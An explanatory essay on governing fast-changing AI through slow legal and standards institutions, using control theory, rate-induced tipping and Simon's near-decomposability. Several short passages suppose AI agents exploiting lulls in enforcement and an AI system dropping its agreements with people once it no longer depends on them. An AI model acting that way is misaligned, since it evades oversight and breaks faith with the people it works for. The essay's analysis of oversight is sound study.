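# Governing systems that combine fast-changing AI with slow human institutions

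## How large is the difference in speed between AI and human institutions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers, screen job applicants and place orders in markets. They do this within institutions, the laws, courts, agencies, standards bodies and constitutions through which people make and enforce shared rules. AI changes much faster than these institutions do. Companies replace their leading AI models within months, while a legislature can spend years on one statute, the courts can spend more years settling what it means, and a constitution may go a generation without amendment. Lawyers and social scientists were writing about mismatches between technology and institutions long before anyone built a useful AI system. AI adds a complication because, unlike a car or a power station, it can also act. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward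 a goal with little step-by-step human direction, can bargain, buy and sell, or send a thousand letters to a government office.

"Fast" can describe two properties, which arguments about AI often confuse. *Speed of action* is how quickly a party perceives, decides and acts within fixed rules. *Speed of change* is how quickly a party's own abilities, aims or numbers alter. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any accountant, but its abilities stay the same, so it has a high speed of action and no speed of change. Institutions also have two speeds. A central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon, under a statute that legislators have not amended for decades. For governing AI, the most important measure of an institution's speed is usually how long it takes to change its own rules.

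### The speeds in 2026

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. A language model writing 50 words a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial system, produces 3,000 words a minute, about thirteen times what a supervisor could read. That comparison covers one model doing one job. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports an upper bound of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist, if they all ran on cheap models. The difference in speed is even larger in tasks that don't depend on human reading, such as trading, where programs respond in millionths of a second.

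METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a popular statistic called the "time horizon" for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. The horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, not its speed of action, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes. The horizon's growth from one model to the next is a measure of speed of change.

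That growth has been steep. METR's original chart had the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which comes to eightfold a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the best 80% horizon as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at three hours and six minutes. (Nobody should read this as a doubling in eighteen days, since the date of a jump depends on when METR tests a model.)

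AI prices have changed faster than time horizons. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI researchers Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that it fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Just under eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

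New models arrive every few months. GPT-5.6 Luna dates from about July 2026, and Hong (2026) had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Capabilities also spread quickly beyond the company that built them. The best open models (those anyone can download) that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

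AI standards and laws take years to write and put into effect. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI in late 2017. The committee published ISO/IEC 22989, its standard for basic concepts and vocabulary, in July 2022, between four and five years later. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and duties under it were still taking effect in 2026.

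If the price of a fixed capability kept falling thirteenfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 100,000 in four and a half years. The actual drop is smaller because the decline slows as a capability ages, but even at 4.7-fold a year, the price would fall by a factor of about 1,000. A committee that began writing a standard on the assumption that only a few rich companies could afford some capability would publish it after the capability had become affordable to a student.

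### A gap with several names

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the general pattern its first well-known name, "cultural lag", in *Social Change* (1922). The term refers to the interval between a change in material conditions and the adjustment of the laws, customs and habits that depend on them. Industrial accidents were a leading example. American factories were full of dangerous machinery by about 1870, but injured workers had to sue under common-law rules that suited small workshops. Most states did not introduce workers' compensation until after 1910, a lag of about forty years.

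Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, narrowed the idea to law in a 2011 book chapter on what he and his co-editors called the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant argued that legislators write statutes as if technology were static, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that might update them have been getting slower. A standard example is the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Storage was expensive then, and a message left on a provider's computer for more than 180 days looked abandoned, so Congress let investigators obtain it without a full search warrant. Within twenty years people were keeping all their correspondence on such computers, but the 180-day rule was still in the statute.

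Legislating earlier is difficult because of a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could steer it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and it is hard to steer. Collingridge's example was an Edwardian royal commission on the motor car, whose members concluded from the evidence they had that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

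The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which some thirty governments support, restates this for AI as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Rapid change worsens both risks, because by the time researchers have gathered evidence about a model, its maker has often replaced it.

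Institutions change at different speeds. In a 2004 article, the economist Gérard Roland divided them into fast-moving and slow-moving kinds. Political institutions and much formal law are fast-moving in Roland's sense because a vote or a revolution can replace them almost overnight, even if they have gone unchanged for decades. Values, beliefs and social norms are slow-moving because they change gradually and nobody can decree them. After 1989, parliaments in eastern Europe wrote new constitutions and commercial codes within a few years, but people's expectations of judges and officials took far longer to change, and the new codes worked badly where the old expectations persisted.

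Even a single procedure can take very different amounts of time. The American states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, about a hundred days after Congress proposed it in 1971. The Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay, took from 1789 until 1992. The four years spent on a standard or the five spent on a statute are therefore better evidence of how fast institutions move in normal times than of what is possible in an emergency. Roland's distinction also suggests that a parliament could pass an emergency statute on AI in a week but would need longer to produce inspectors who understood the systems and to win public trust in those inspectors.

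### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best-known attempt to imagine a much wider gap, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compress every discovery, invention and political upheaval between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in 1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The real crisis left time for the president's advisers to change their minds. Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote afterwards that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

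MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about an uneven speed-up, which they call asymmetric acceleration. Faster research does not make people think, learn or negotiate faster, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. They note that if everything sped up tenfold, including thinking, talking and voting, the same history would happen sooner. They compare the uneven case to a century in which technology arrives at its ordinary rate but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

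The missile crisis is a slightly awkward illustration of that point because its pace depended largely on how quickly people in two governments read each other's messages and argued about them. Ten times as much technology would not have made the Soviet leadership argue ten times faster. The thirty-one-hour version becomes realistic when machines make some of the moves, or when a new weapon leaves so little warning that waiting amounts to a decision.

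MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in a decade because of how fast AI research effort could grow. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. For AI, the efficiency of running a model of given ability improves about tenfold a year, and the stock of computing hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two, they estimate that the effective population of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. Once that population does as much research as humans do, they argue, the growth of total research effort would rise from a few per cent a year to something like the AI rate, and technological progress would speed up too.

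They describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. That ratio compares annual percentages (2,400% against about 4%), which makes the contrast look larger than a comparison of doubling times would. Human effort growing at 4% a year doubles in about eighteen years, and AI effort growing 25-fold a year doubles in about eleven weeks, a ratio nearer 80, which is still enormous. The inputs to AI have also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

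The step from research effort to technology is weaker. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the results from one particle accelerator, and a drug trial has to last long enough to show whether patients get better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation. Their critics focus on the next step, from having a technology to using it in everyday life.

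### The case that there is time

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will transform society the way electricity and the internet did, over decades, as people work out what to do with it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, which goes only as fast as people and firms can reorganise their work. Their historical model is electricity, which brought factories little gain for nearly forty years after the first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign the factory floor around it.

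Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. They cite a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Experiences like that make hospitals and their regulators careful. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of headline figures for AI use. A 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

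If this is right, comparing a thirteenfold price fall with a four-year standard is misleading. Institutions would have to keep pace with how hospitals, banks and schools use AI, and these are slow too, partly because of existing rules.

I think the underlying disagreement is about which uses of AI the rules have to cover. Bad hospital software can harm patients only if a hospital installs it, so slow adoption protects them while regulators learn. A model that finds security holes in other people's software can do harm once a single attacker uses it. AI companies also adopt new models faster than any hospital, since they can use each model to help build the next without asking an outside purchaser or licensing board. For a capability like finding security holes, the delay that matters is the year or less before a comparable model runs on a home computer, so the forty years factories took to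 electrify offer little reassurance.

### What 2026 has added

AI adoption has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, but uneven. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than the personal computer had. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about counts of users like these, which don't measure how intensively people use AI, but intensity is rising too. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. These figures don't show that firms have reorganized around AI.

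The normal-technology view has better support on capability. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's overall capability index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgment, also supports this view. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Kapoor told reporters that the shortfall on open-ended work was no surprise. However, the update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in it Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

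In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimates how far AI's performance on benchmarks exceeds its performance at work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam compares this with OpenAI's data on how AI performs in its own research and finds the extrapolation 133 times too long, which implies a working horizon of about twelve minutes. Google's data imply about nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. Naam discusses some of the objections to these findings, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that published data and that some of the tasks in the data may have been impossible for anyone.

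The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

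Five days later, METR's estimate had changed a prominent forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about two years. Before the estimate, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure raised to about 75% in July. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group now infers.

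The Forecasting Research Institute got a very different answer in April and May 2026, when it asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records on past predictions, said 2047. The milestones differ somewhat, and the panel answered before METR's assessment came out, but neither fact explains a twenty-year gap. Both groups have recently predicted slower progress than occurred. The panel's median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos was within twenty minutes of that before the survey closed.

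Rule-makers would need different plans under the two forecasts. If a committee started work on a new AI standard in December 2026 and spent as long on it as ISO and IEC spent on their vocabulary, it would publish in the second half of 2031. That is nearly two decades before the panel's median date. If the AI Futures Project is right, the systems under discussion would already have outperformed the committee's members during most of its meetings.

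## When can a slow controller govern a fast system?

A committee that publishes a standard after its subject has changed is correcting errors in an earlier version of that subject. Engineers constantly face milder versions of this problem, because every controller, from a thermostat to an autopilot, acts on information that is at least slightly old. Control theory gives fairly exact conditions under which corrections based on old information still work, and political scientists began to borrow from it in the 1960s.

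The best-known borrower was Karl Deutsch, in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Deutsch noted that "government" comes from a Greek root for the steersman's art, and that a "governor" is also the device that controls a steam engine. A steersman needs a goal, information about how far the ship is from it and how the last turn of the wheel changed that distance, and the means to turn again. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction opposes the error. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) uses Deutsch's book to model the US Congress and quotes the book's definitions at length.

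For Deutsch, a controller's success in reaching a moving target depended on four quantities. *Load* is how far and how fast the target moves. *Lag* is the time between receiving information about the target and carrying out the response. *Gain* is how much behaviour changes with each corrective step. *Lead* is how far ahead the controller can accurately predict the target's position. More load or lag always makes success less likely, and more lead always makes it more likely. More gain helps up to a point, then can do harm.

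Deutsch divided a government's lag into stages. Policymakers have to notice a new situation, decide, consult and send out orders, and then officials and citizens have to change their habits. A government that passes a law quickly can therefore still respond slowly if the other stages take a long time.

### Correcting an old error

In *The shower equation*, the mathematician Chris Budd (2021) uses a shower to explain why gain can do harm. The water is cold, so you turn up the hot tap. Nothing changes while the hot water travels through the pipes, so you turn the tap up further. Then the water arrives far too hot, you turn the tap down, and the same thing happens in reverse.

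Let x be the error, the distance between where things are and where they should be. Let k be the correction rate, the share of a remaining error that the controller removes per unit of time, and let T be the feedback delay, the time between a change in the system and the correction taking effect. Then

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

The left side is how fast the error is changing now, and the right side is the correction, which is proportional to the error a time T earlier. With no delay, the error shrinks smoothly to zero however large k is. With a delay, the outcome depends on kT, which is roughly the share of the error that the controller tries to correct before it sees the effect of its first correction.

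Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the two thresholds for kT. If kT is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the error can die away without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the error overshoots in shrinking swings. Above π/2 the swings grow, so the controller makes the error worse.

The lower threshold comes from assuming that the error decays smoothly, as x = e^(−at). Substituting that into the equation gives k = a·e^(−aT). The right side is largest when a = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so the error cannot decay smoothly if kT is greater than 1/e. At the upper threshold, the error swings without growing or shrinking, as x = cos(ωt). This satisfies the equation when ω = k and ωT = π/2, so the threshold is kT = π/2. Each correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, which makes the full cycle four times the delay, as Ohira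 and Ohira (2022) note in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*. A two-year delay would give an eight-year cycle.

With a two-year delay, k has to stay below about 0.79 per year for stability and at or below about 0.18 to avoid overshoot. Suppose a new product leaves a safety rule 100 points too lax, and an agency tightens it at a pace that would close the gap in one year (k = 1, so kT = 2). The tightening starts to take effect after two years, and after three years the rule is exactly right. But the agency is still acting on reports from the end of year one, so it keeps tightening, and after five years the rule is 150 points too strict. The agency then reverses course, and late in the ninth year the rule is about 208 points too lax, roughly double the original gap.

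An agency with a long delay does badly if it reacts violently, but reacting gently makes it slow to correct errors. With k at the no-overshoot limit of 0.18, the same agency needs just over nine years to remove 90% of a new error, including the initial two-year delay. Raising k to 0.25 cuts this to a little over six years but causes an overshoot of about 4%.

The thresholds apply to kT, so even a short delay can cause trouble if the controller reacts fast enough. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, examined half a second of trading in shares of the oil company Suncor. Price reports arrived late in three bunches, and the price lurched again within milliseconds of each one. Johnson attributes the lurches to trading programs mistaking the bunches for bursts of activity. Half a second of trading is thin evidence, but it shows how short a troublesome delay can be.

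Governments also have more than one delay. A public warning may take days, official guidance months and a statute years. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a loop that is stable with one fixed delay is also stable when its delays are spread around the same average. The single-delay limit is therefore conservative, though a few quick channels help little if the average delay is still two years.

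### Following a target that grows

The right shower temperature stays fixed, but the right amount of testing, inspection or security work for AI may keep growing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the worry as an inequality: the time between consequential changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. According to the paper, this alone doesn't prove that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, or deployment can wait. The paper also leaves open how far behind a slow controller would fall.

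A simple tracking model gives an answer. Suppose a regulator needs testing capacity y, has capacity x, and closes the gap at rate k, so that x′ = k(y − x). If the need rises by a fixed amount each year, the regulator ends up a constant distance behind, equal to the speed of the target divided by k. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, derive this result for climate models. If the need instead grows exponentially at rate g, the regulator's capacity settles at a constant share c of it. Putting x = cy into the equation gives gc = k(1 − c), so c = k/(g + k), and the shortfall is

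g/(g + k)

With k at 0.69 a year, the regulator would close half of a fixed gap in a year. If the need doubles every year, g is also 0.69 and the regulator has half the capacity it should. If the need doubles every four months, g is 2.08 and the shortfall is 75%. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every four months for models released since 2024, though nobody knows whether the need for testing grows at the same pace. Even when the percentage shortfall stays constant, the absolute gap doubles whenever the need does.

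For the regulator to trail the target by only 10%, k has to be nine times g. The regulator would then have to close half of any gap in a ninth of the target's doubling time, which is about six weeks if the target doubles yearly and two weeks if it doubles every four months. Yearly doubling requires a k of about 6.2 a year. At that rate, the correction overshoots if feedback is delayed by more than about three weeks and becomes unstable if the delay exceeds about three months.

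So the regulator needs a high k to keep up with growth but a low k to avoid overshooting because of the delay. Adding the delay to the tracking model changes the shortfall to g/(g + k·e^(−gT)), because the regulator responds to a gap measured when the target was smaller. With a two-year delay and a need that doubles yearly, a regulator that avoids overshoot (k = 0.18) eventually falls short by 94%. Raising k to the edge of instability reduces the shortfall only to 78%. If the need doubles every four months, it grows sixty-fourfold during the delay, and the shortfall is over 99% even at the edge of instability.

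The regulator with k = 0.69 and no delay can use Deutsch's lead to keep up exactly, provided it knows how fast the need is growing. It should aim at twice today's need if the need doubles yearly, and at four times today's need if it doubles every four months. If it prepares for the faster growth and the slower occurs, it ends up with double the capacity it needs, and the opposite mistake leaves it with half. Forecasters differ by twenty years over when AI will outperform professionals, so they can't tell the regulator which mistake it is about to make.

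American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes an engineering remedy that takes less foresight. In derivative feedback, the controller responds to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. A cruise control with this feature eases off as the car nears the set speed, which damps the swings in speed. A regulator could likewise act on a rising trend in incidents before the total became alarming. But trends are noisier than levels. An AI benchmark score can appear to jump because somebody tested a new model that week, so a regulator that reacts strongly to trends could end up responding to when tests were run.

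### When a controller loses its footing

Real institutions can weaken as they fall behind, whereas the controller in the tracking model pulls harder the further behind it falls. For example, a benefits office might start receiving thousands of AI-written appeals. As the backlog grows, more people phone to ask about their cases, and answering them leaves staff less time to decide appeals. Past some point, a larger backlog means the office decides fewer appeals.

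Ashwin and colleagues studied a general version of this, which they call rate-induced tipping: a system that can adapt to a change in its surroundings fails because the change comes too fast. One of their examples is

x′ = (x + L)² − m

Here x is the state of the system, L is an outside condition and m is a fixed positive number. While L is constant, the system has a stable resting point at x = −L − √m and a point of no return at x = −L + √m, beyond which it runs away. The system is like a ball resting in a valley, with a hilltop 2√m away.

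If L now rises steadily at rate r, the valley and the hilltop both move at speed r, and the ball has to follow. But the square in the equation is never negative, so x can never fall faster than m. If r is less than m, the ball trails a little behind the bottom of the valley but stays in it. If r is greater than m, the valley moves ahead of the ball, the hilltop passes underneath, and the ball rolls down the other side. This happens even though the valley keeps its shape, so the system could have rested safely at any value of L if L had risen to it slowly enough.

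The size of the change matters as well as the speed. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) show in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* that, in their examples, tipping is possible only if the hilltop ends up beyond the valley's original position. In the equation above, a total rise in L of 2√m or less can't tip the system at any speed. With m = 1, a sudden jump tips the system if it is larger than 2, while a rise at a speed of 1.5 has to continue until L has gained about 4.

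Ritchie and colleagues give an example from England's semi-final at the 1990 World Cup. Electricity grid operators expected viewers to switch on kettles and lights after the match and prepared for high demand, but they had not planned for extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose so fast that controllers had too little time to react, and England narrowly avoided a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the speed of the rise, rather than its peak, was the problem.

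They also warn that reversing a dangerous trend can save a system, but reversing it too fast may cause tipping on the way back. A government might run into this if it let hospitals come to depend on an AI system over five years and then banned it overnight.

Neither paper fits its equations to a political institution, so neither gives a value of m for a court or a benefits office. Deutsch's book does suggest that m would rise with what he calls "learning capacity", which, in Powell's summary, depends on the resources a political system has not already committed. An office with spare staff can absorb a surge in work that would overwhelm one at full capacity, even if both do equally well in an ordinary month.

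### Why slow control often works

Slow controllers govern fast systems every day, despite the difficulties described so far. A central bank that meets eight times a year influences markets that trade in microseconds. A speed limit that a council set in 1995 still governs drivers who make hundreds of small decisions a minute. Neither the bank nor the council tries to correct individual trades or driving decisions.

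In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why this can work. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, temperatures within each room are nearly equal, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at about the same temperature.

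Simon called such a system "nearly decomposable", and he and the economist Albert Ando had published the mathematics in 1961. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it affects them only through its average temperature. In Simon's illustrative figures, heat flows at a rate of 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and at 1 or 2 through the walls between rooms, so the cubicles settle long before the rooms do. After the first few hours, a controller therefore needs only one thermometer per room, and the caretaker can adjust the heating once a day.

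Engineers call this structure timescale separation. The fast parts settle before the slow parts change much, so engineers can treat each separately. Electricity grids rely on this. The European grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls whenever demand exceeds supply. If a large power station fails, several layers of control respond in turn. The times below are typical of continental Europe.

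| Layer | What responds | Time to full response |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | The spinning mass of turbines and generators | Immediate |
| Primary reserve | Automatic controls at individual power stations and batteries | 30 seconds |
| Secondary reserve | A central computer that adjusts many stations | 5 minutes |
| Tertiary reserve | Stations that operators call on | 12½ minutes |
| Scheduling | Markets and planners preparing the next day's supply | About a day |

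Inertia slows the fall in frequency, and primary reserve halts it but leaves the frequency a little low. Secondary reserve then brings the frequency back to 50 hertz and frees the primary reserve for the next failure. Secondary reserve takes ten times as long as primary reserve, which helps keep the two from working against each other. People do very little in the first half-minute, but years earlier they wrote the rules for how each station must respond. If the reserves fail and the frequency drops to about 49 hertz, equipment starts disconnecting customers automatically, much as a circuit breaker halts trading on a stock exchange.

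The layers correct only the errors they measure. In April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about half a minute after a surge in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. Frequency reserves make up for a shortage of power, and by the time the disconnections had caused a shortage, the collapse was too far along for the reserves to stop.

Two conditions in Simon's account matter for AI. First, the parts of the system have to be only weakly connected. Simon noted that consumption is an exception in economics, because consumers buy from nearly every industry and so tie together parts of the economy that would otherwise be nearly separate. An AI model used by thousands of banks, hospitals and agencies would connect them in a similar way, since a fault in it would appear in all of them at once. Second, the fast parts have to settle. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises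 the objection that in a non-linear system, where small differences can have large effects, it may be impossible to separate one part's influence from another's. If a small disturbance inside one part can change the whole system, a single measurement of each part is no longer enough to govern it.

Timescale separation helps a slow controller govern a system that acts quickly far more than one that changes quickly. A nineteenth-century contract law can govern a million automated purchases a second, provided that the software making them stays within familiar bounds and the effects die down. The law helps much less when the software gains new abilities every few months. The grid's rules work because the kinds of machine connected to it change over decades. Wind and solar farms, most of which contribute no spinning mass, have reduced the grid's inertia gradually, so engineers have had years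 to adjust the reserves. A thirty-second reserve would help little if operators had to replace every power station twice a year with a design nobody had run before.

### From showers to parliaments

The most obvious obstacle to applying this to politics is measurement. A grid operator can read the error in hertz, and every operator agrees that 49.8 is too low. An AI law has no such measure. The American rule that let investigators read emails older than 180 days without a full warrant looked like a growing error to people who cared about privacy. An investigator might have seen no error, or one in the other direction. Deutsch recognised that political systems also change their own goals, gradually as a population's culture shifts or suddenly in a revolution. A model with a fixed target therefore leaves out much of the purpose of parliaments, which is to debate what the target should be.

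Feedback delay is easier to estimate than the error, because laws and court cases have dates. The correction rate is harder to estimate, and without it nobody can say whether a given legislature is above or below the π/2 threshold. The exact thresholds are best taken as a guide to which combinations of delay and correction rate are dangerous. A long delay combined with a very strong response is dangerous even when the error can't be measured precisely.

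Slow institutions can also decide how to respond before a problem arises. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots that run on general-purpose AI models, proposes adjustments that begin when a chosen indicator crosses a threshold, before the disruption becomes entrenched. The legislature would debate the response in advance, which would remove most of the delay once it was needed. General laws can also reduce the need for new legislation. For example, the old rule that people must take reasonable care lets courts decide cases involving machines that nobody had imagined when the rule arose, so the legislature doesn't have to respond to every new product.

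Unlike a thermostat, a government agency may have a reason to avoid measuring its own performance. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* cites Jennifer Pahlka, a writer on government reform, who observes that fear of lawsuits often leads to rules that shield agencies from criticism, and therefore from information about how well they are performing. In an agency like that, the delay in the equation is effectively infinite for some kinds of error, and faster procedures won't help because reports of those errors never arrive.

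The governed party can adapt too. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated companies learn and reorganise, often shifting risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, and that a rule's largest effects may appear long after it takes effect. This adaptation might make the delay problem worse, and Itkin (2026) tested a similar idea in a simulation in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*.

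In Itkin's model, people either conform or break the rules. Breaking the rules benefits them unless the institution punishes it, and the institution decides how much to punish using old information about how common rule-breaking is. For small disturbances, the model reduces to the shower equation, with the same limit of π/2. The correction rate now depends partly on how sharply punishment rises once rule-breaking passes a threshold. Doubling that sharpness roughly halves the longest delay at which the system remains stable, so an institution that ignores a problem for a long time and then cracks down hard is especially prone to swings. In the simplified equation, rule-breaking surges and collapses in cycles, but the swings don't grow for ever.

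Itkin then simulated a network of 240 agents, using three kinds of agent in turn. Agents with fixed habits never produced a runaway, meaning a swing large enough to cross a set level of rule-breaking, however long the delay. Agents that responded immediately to the current level of enforcement were completely stable with no delay, but with a delay of eight steps or more, 96% of runs ended in a runaway. Agents that learned from their history of punishment fell between the two, with 66% of runs ending in a runaway at a delay of twenty steps. They remembered past crackdowns, so they were slower to exploit lulls in enforcement. Even without any delay, though, only about 42% of their runs were stable.

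Itkin calls the simplified equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and the simulated agents are far cruder than a company or a modern AI system. Still, the result suggests that the cleverest subjects are not necessarily the hardest to govern slowly. In the simulation, trouble came mainly from agents that exploited each lull in enforcement. An AI agent that checked every hour which rules an agency was enforcing, and immediately adjusted its conduct, would behave much like them. One that followed the written rule whether or not the agency was enforcing it would be closer to the agents with fixed habits, which stayed stable at every delay Itkin tried.

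## What would stability mean between people and AI systems that change at different rates?

In Itkin's simulation, a run was stable if rule-breaking stayed below a set level. People who hope for a stable relationship between humanity and AI may instead want life to return to normal after a disturbance, or society to survive shocks without becoming a different kind of society. Or they may want rules that every party continues to prefer keeping, or a balance of power in which no side can dominate. An arrangement can have one of these kinds of stability without the others, and unequal rates of change threaten each in a different way.

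### Four meanings of stability

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) distinguished a system's stability from its ability to survive. He defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Returning is harder if the equilibrium keeps moving, as it does when the regulator needs more and more testing.

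Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb shocks without turning into a different system. Holling calls the range of conditions from which a system can recover its "domain of attraction", which is the valley in the rolling-ball example. In one of Holling's cases, a small crater lake in Italy remained unproductive from the last glacial period until Roman times, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then the Romans built the Via Cassia in about 171 BC, which slightly altered how water reached the lake, and the lake's whole ecosystem changed. On the Great Lakes, fleets took large, steady catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for years before the populations suddenly collapsed, and the fish did not recover even after the fleets fished less.

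Rapid change can push a system out of its domain, as in rate-induced tipping. Slow change can also shrink the domain while daily measurements look normal, as the steady catches did. Holling therefore warned that managing a fishery for a constant maximum yield might raise the risk of extinction.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI model do all its staff scheduling. When the model fails, a backup copy takes over within a minute, and waiting times hardly vary. The hospital is more stable than it was when tired managers drew up the rota, in the sense that it returns to normal faster. But if those managers have left, it is also less resilient, because a fault that disabled both copies for a week might close it.

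A self-enforcing institution is a set of rules that each party prefers to keep, given that the others keep them. Whether a party prefers to keep them depends on what it could gain by breaking them, which changes with its abilities. An AI system that needs people to run its data centres has a reason to keep an agreement with them, and may lose that reason once robots can do the work. (Whether parties can bargain around such a shift is a separate problem.)

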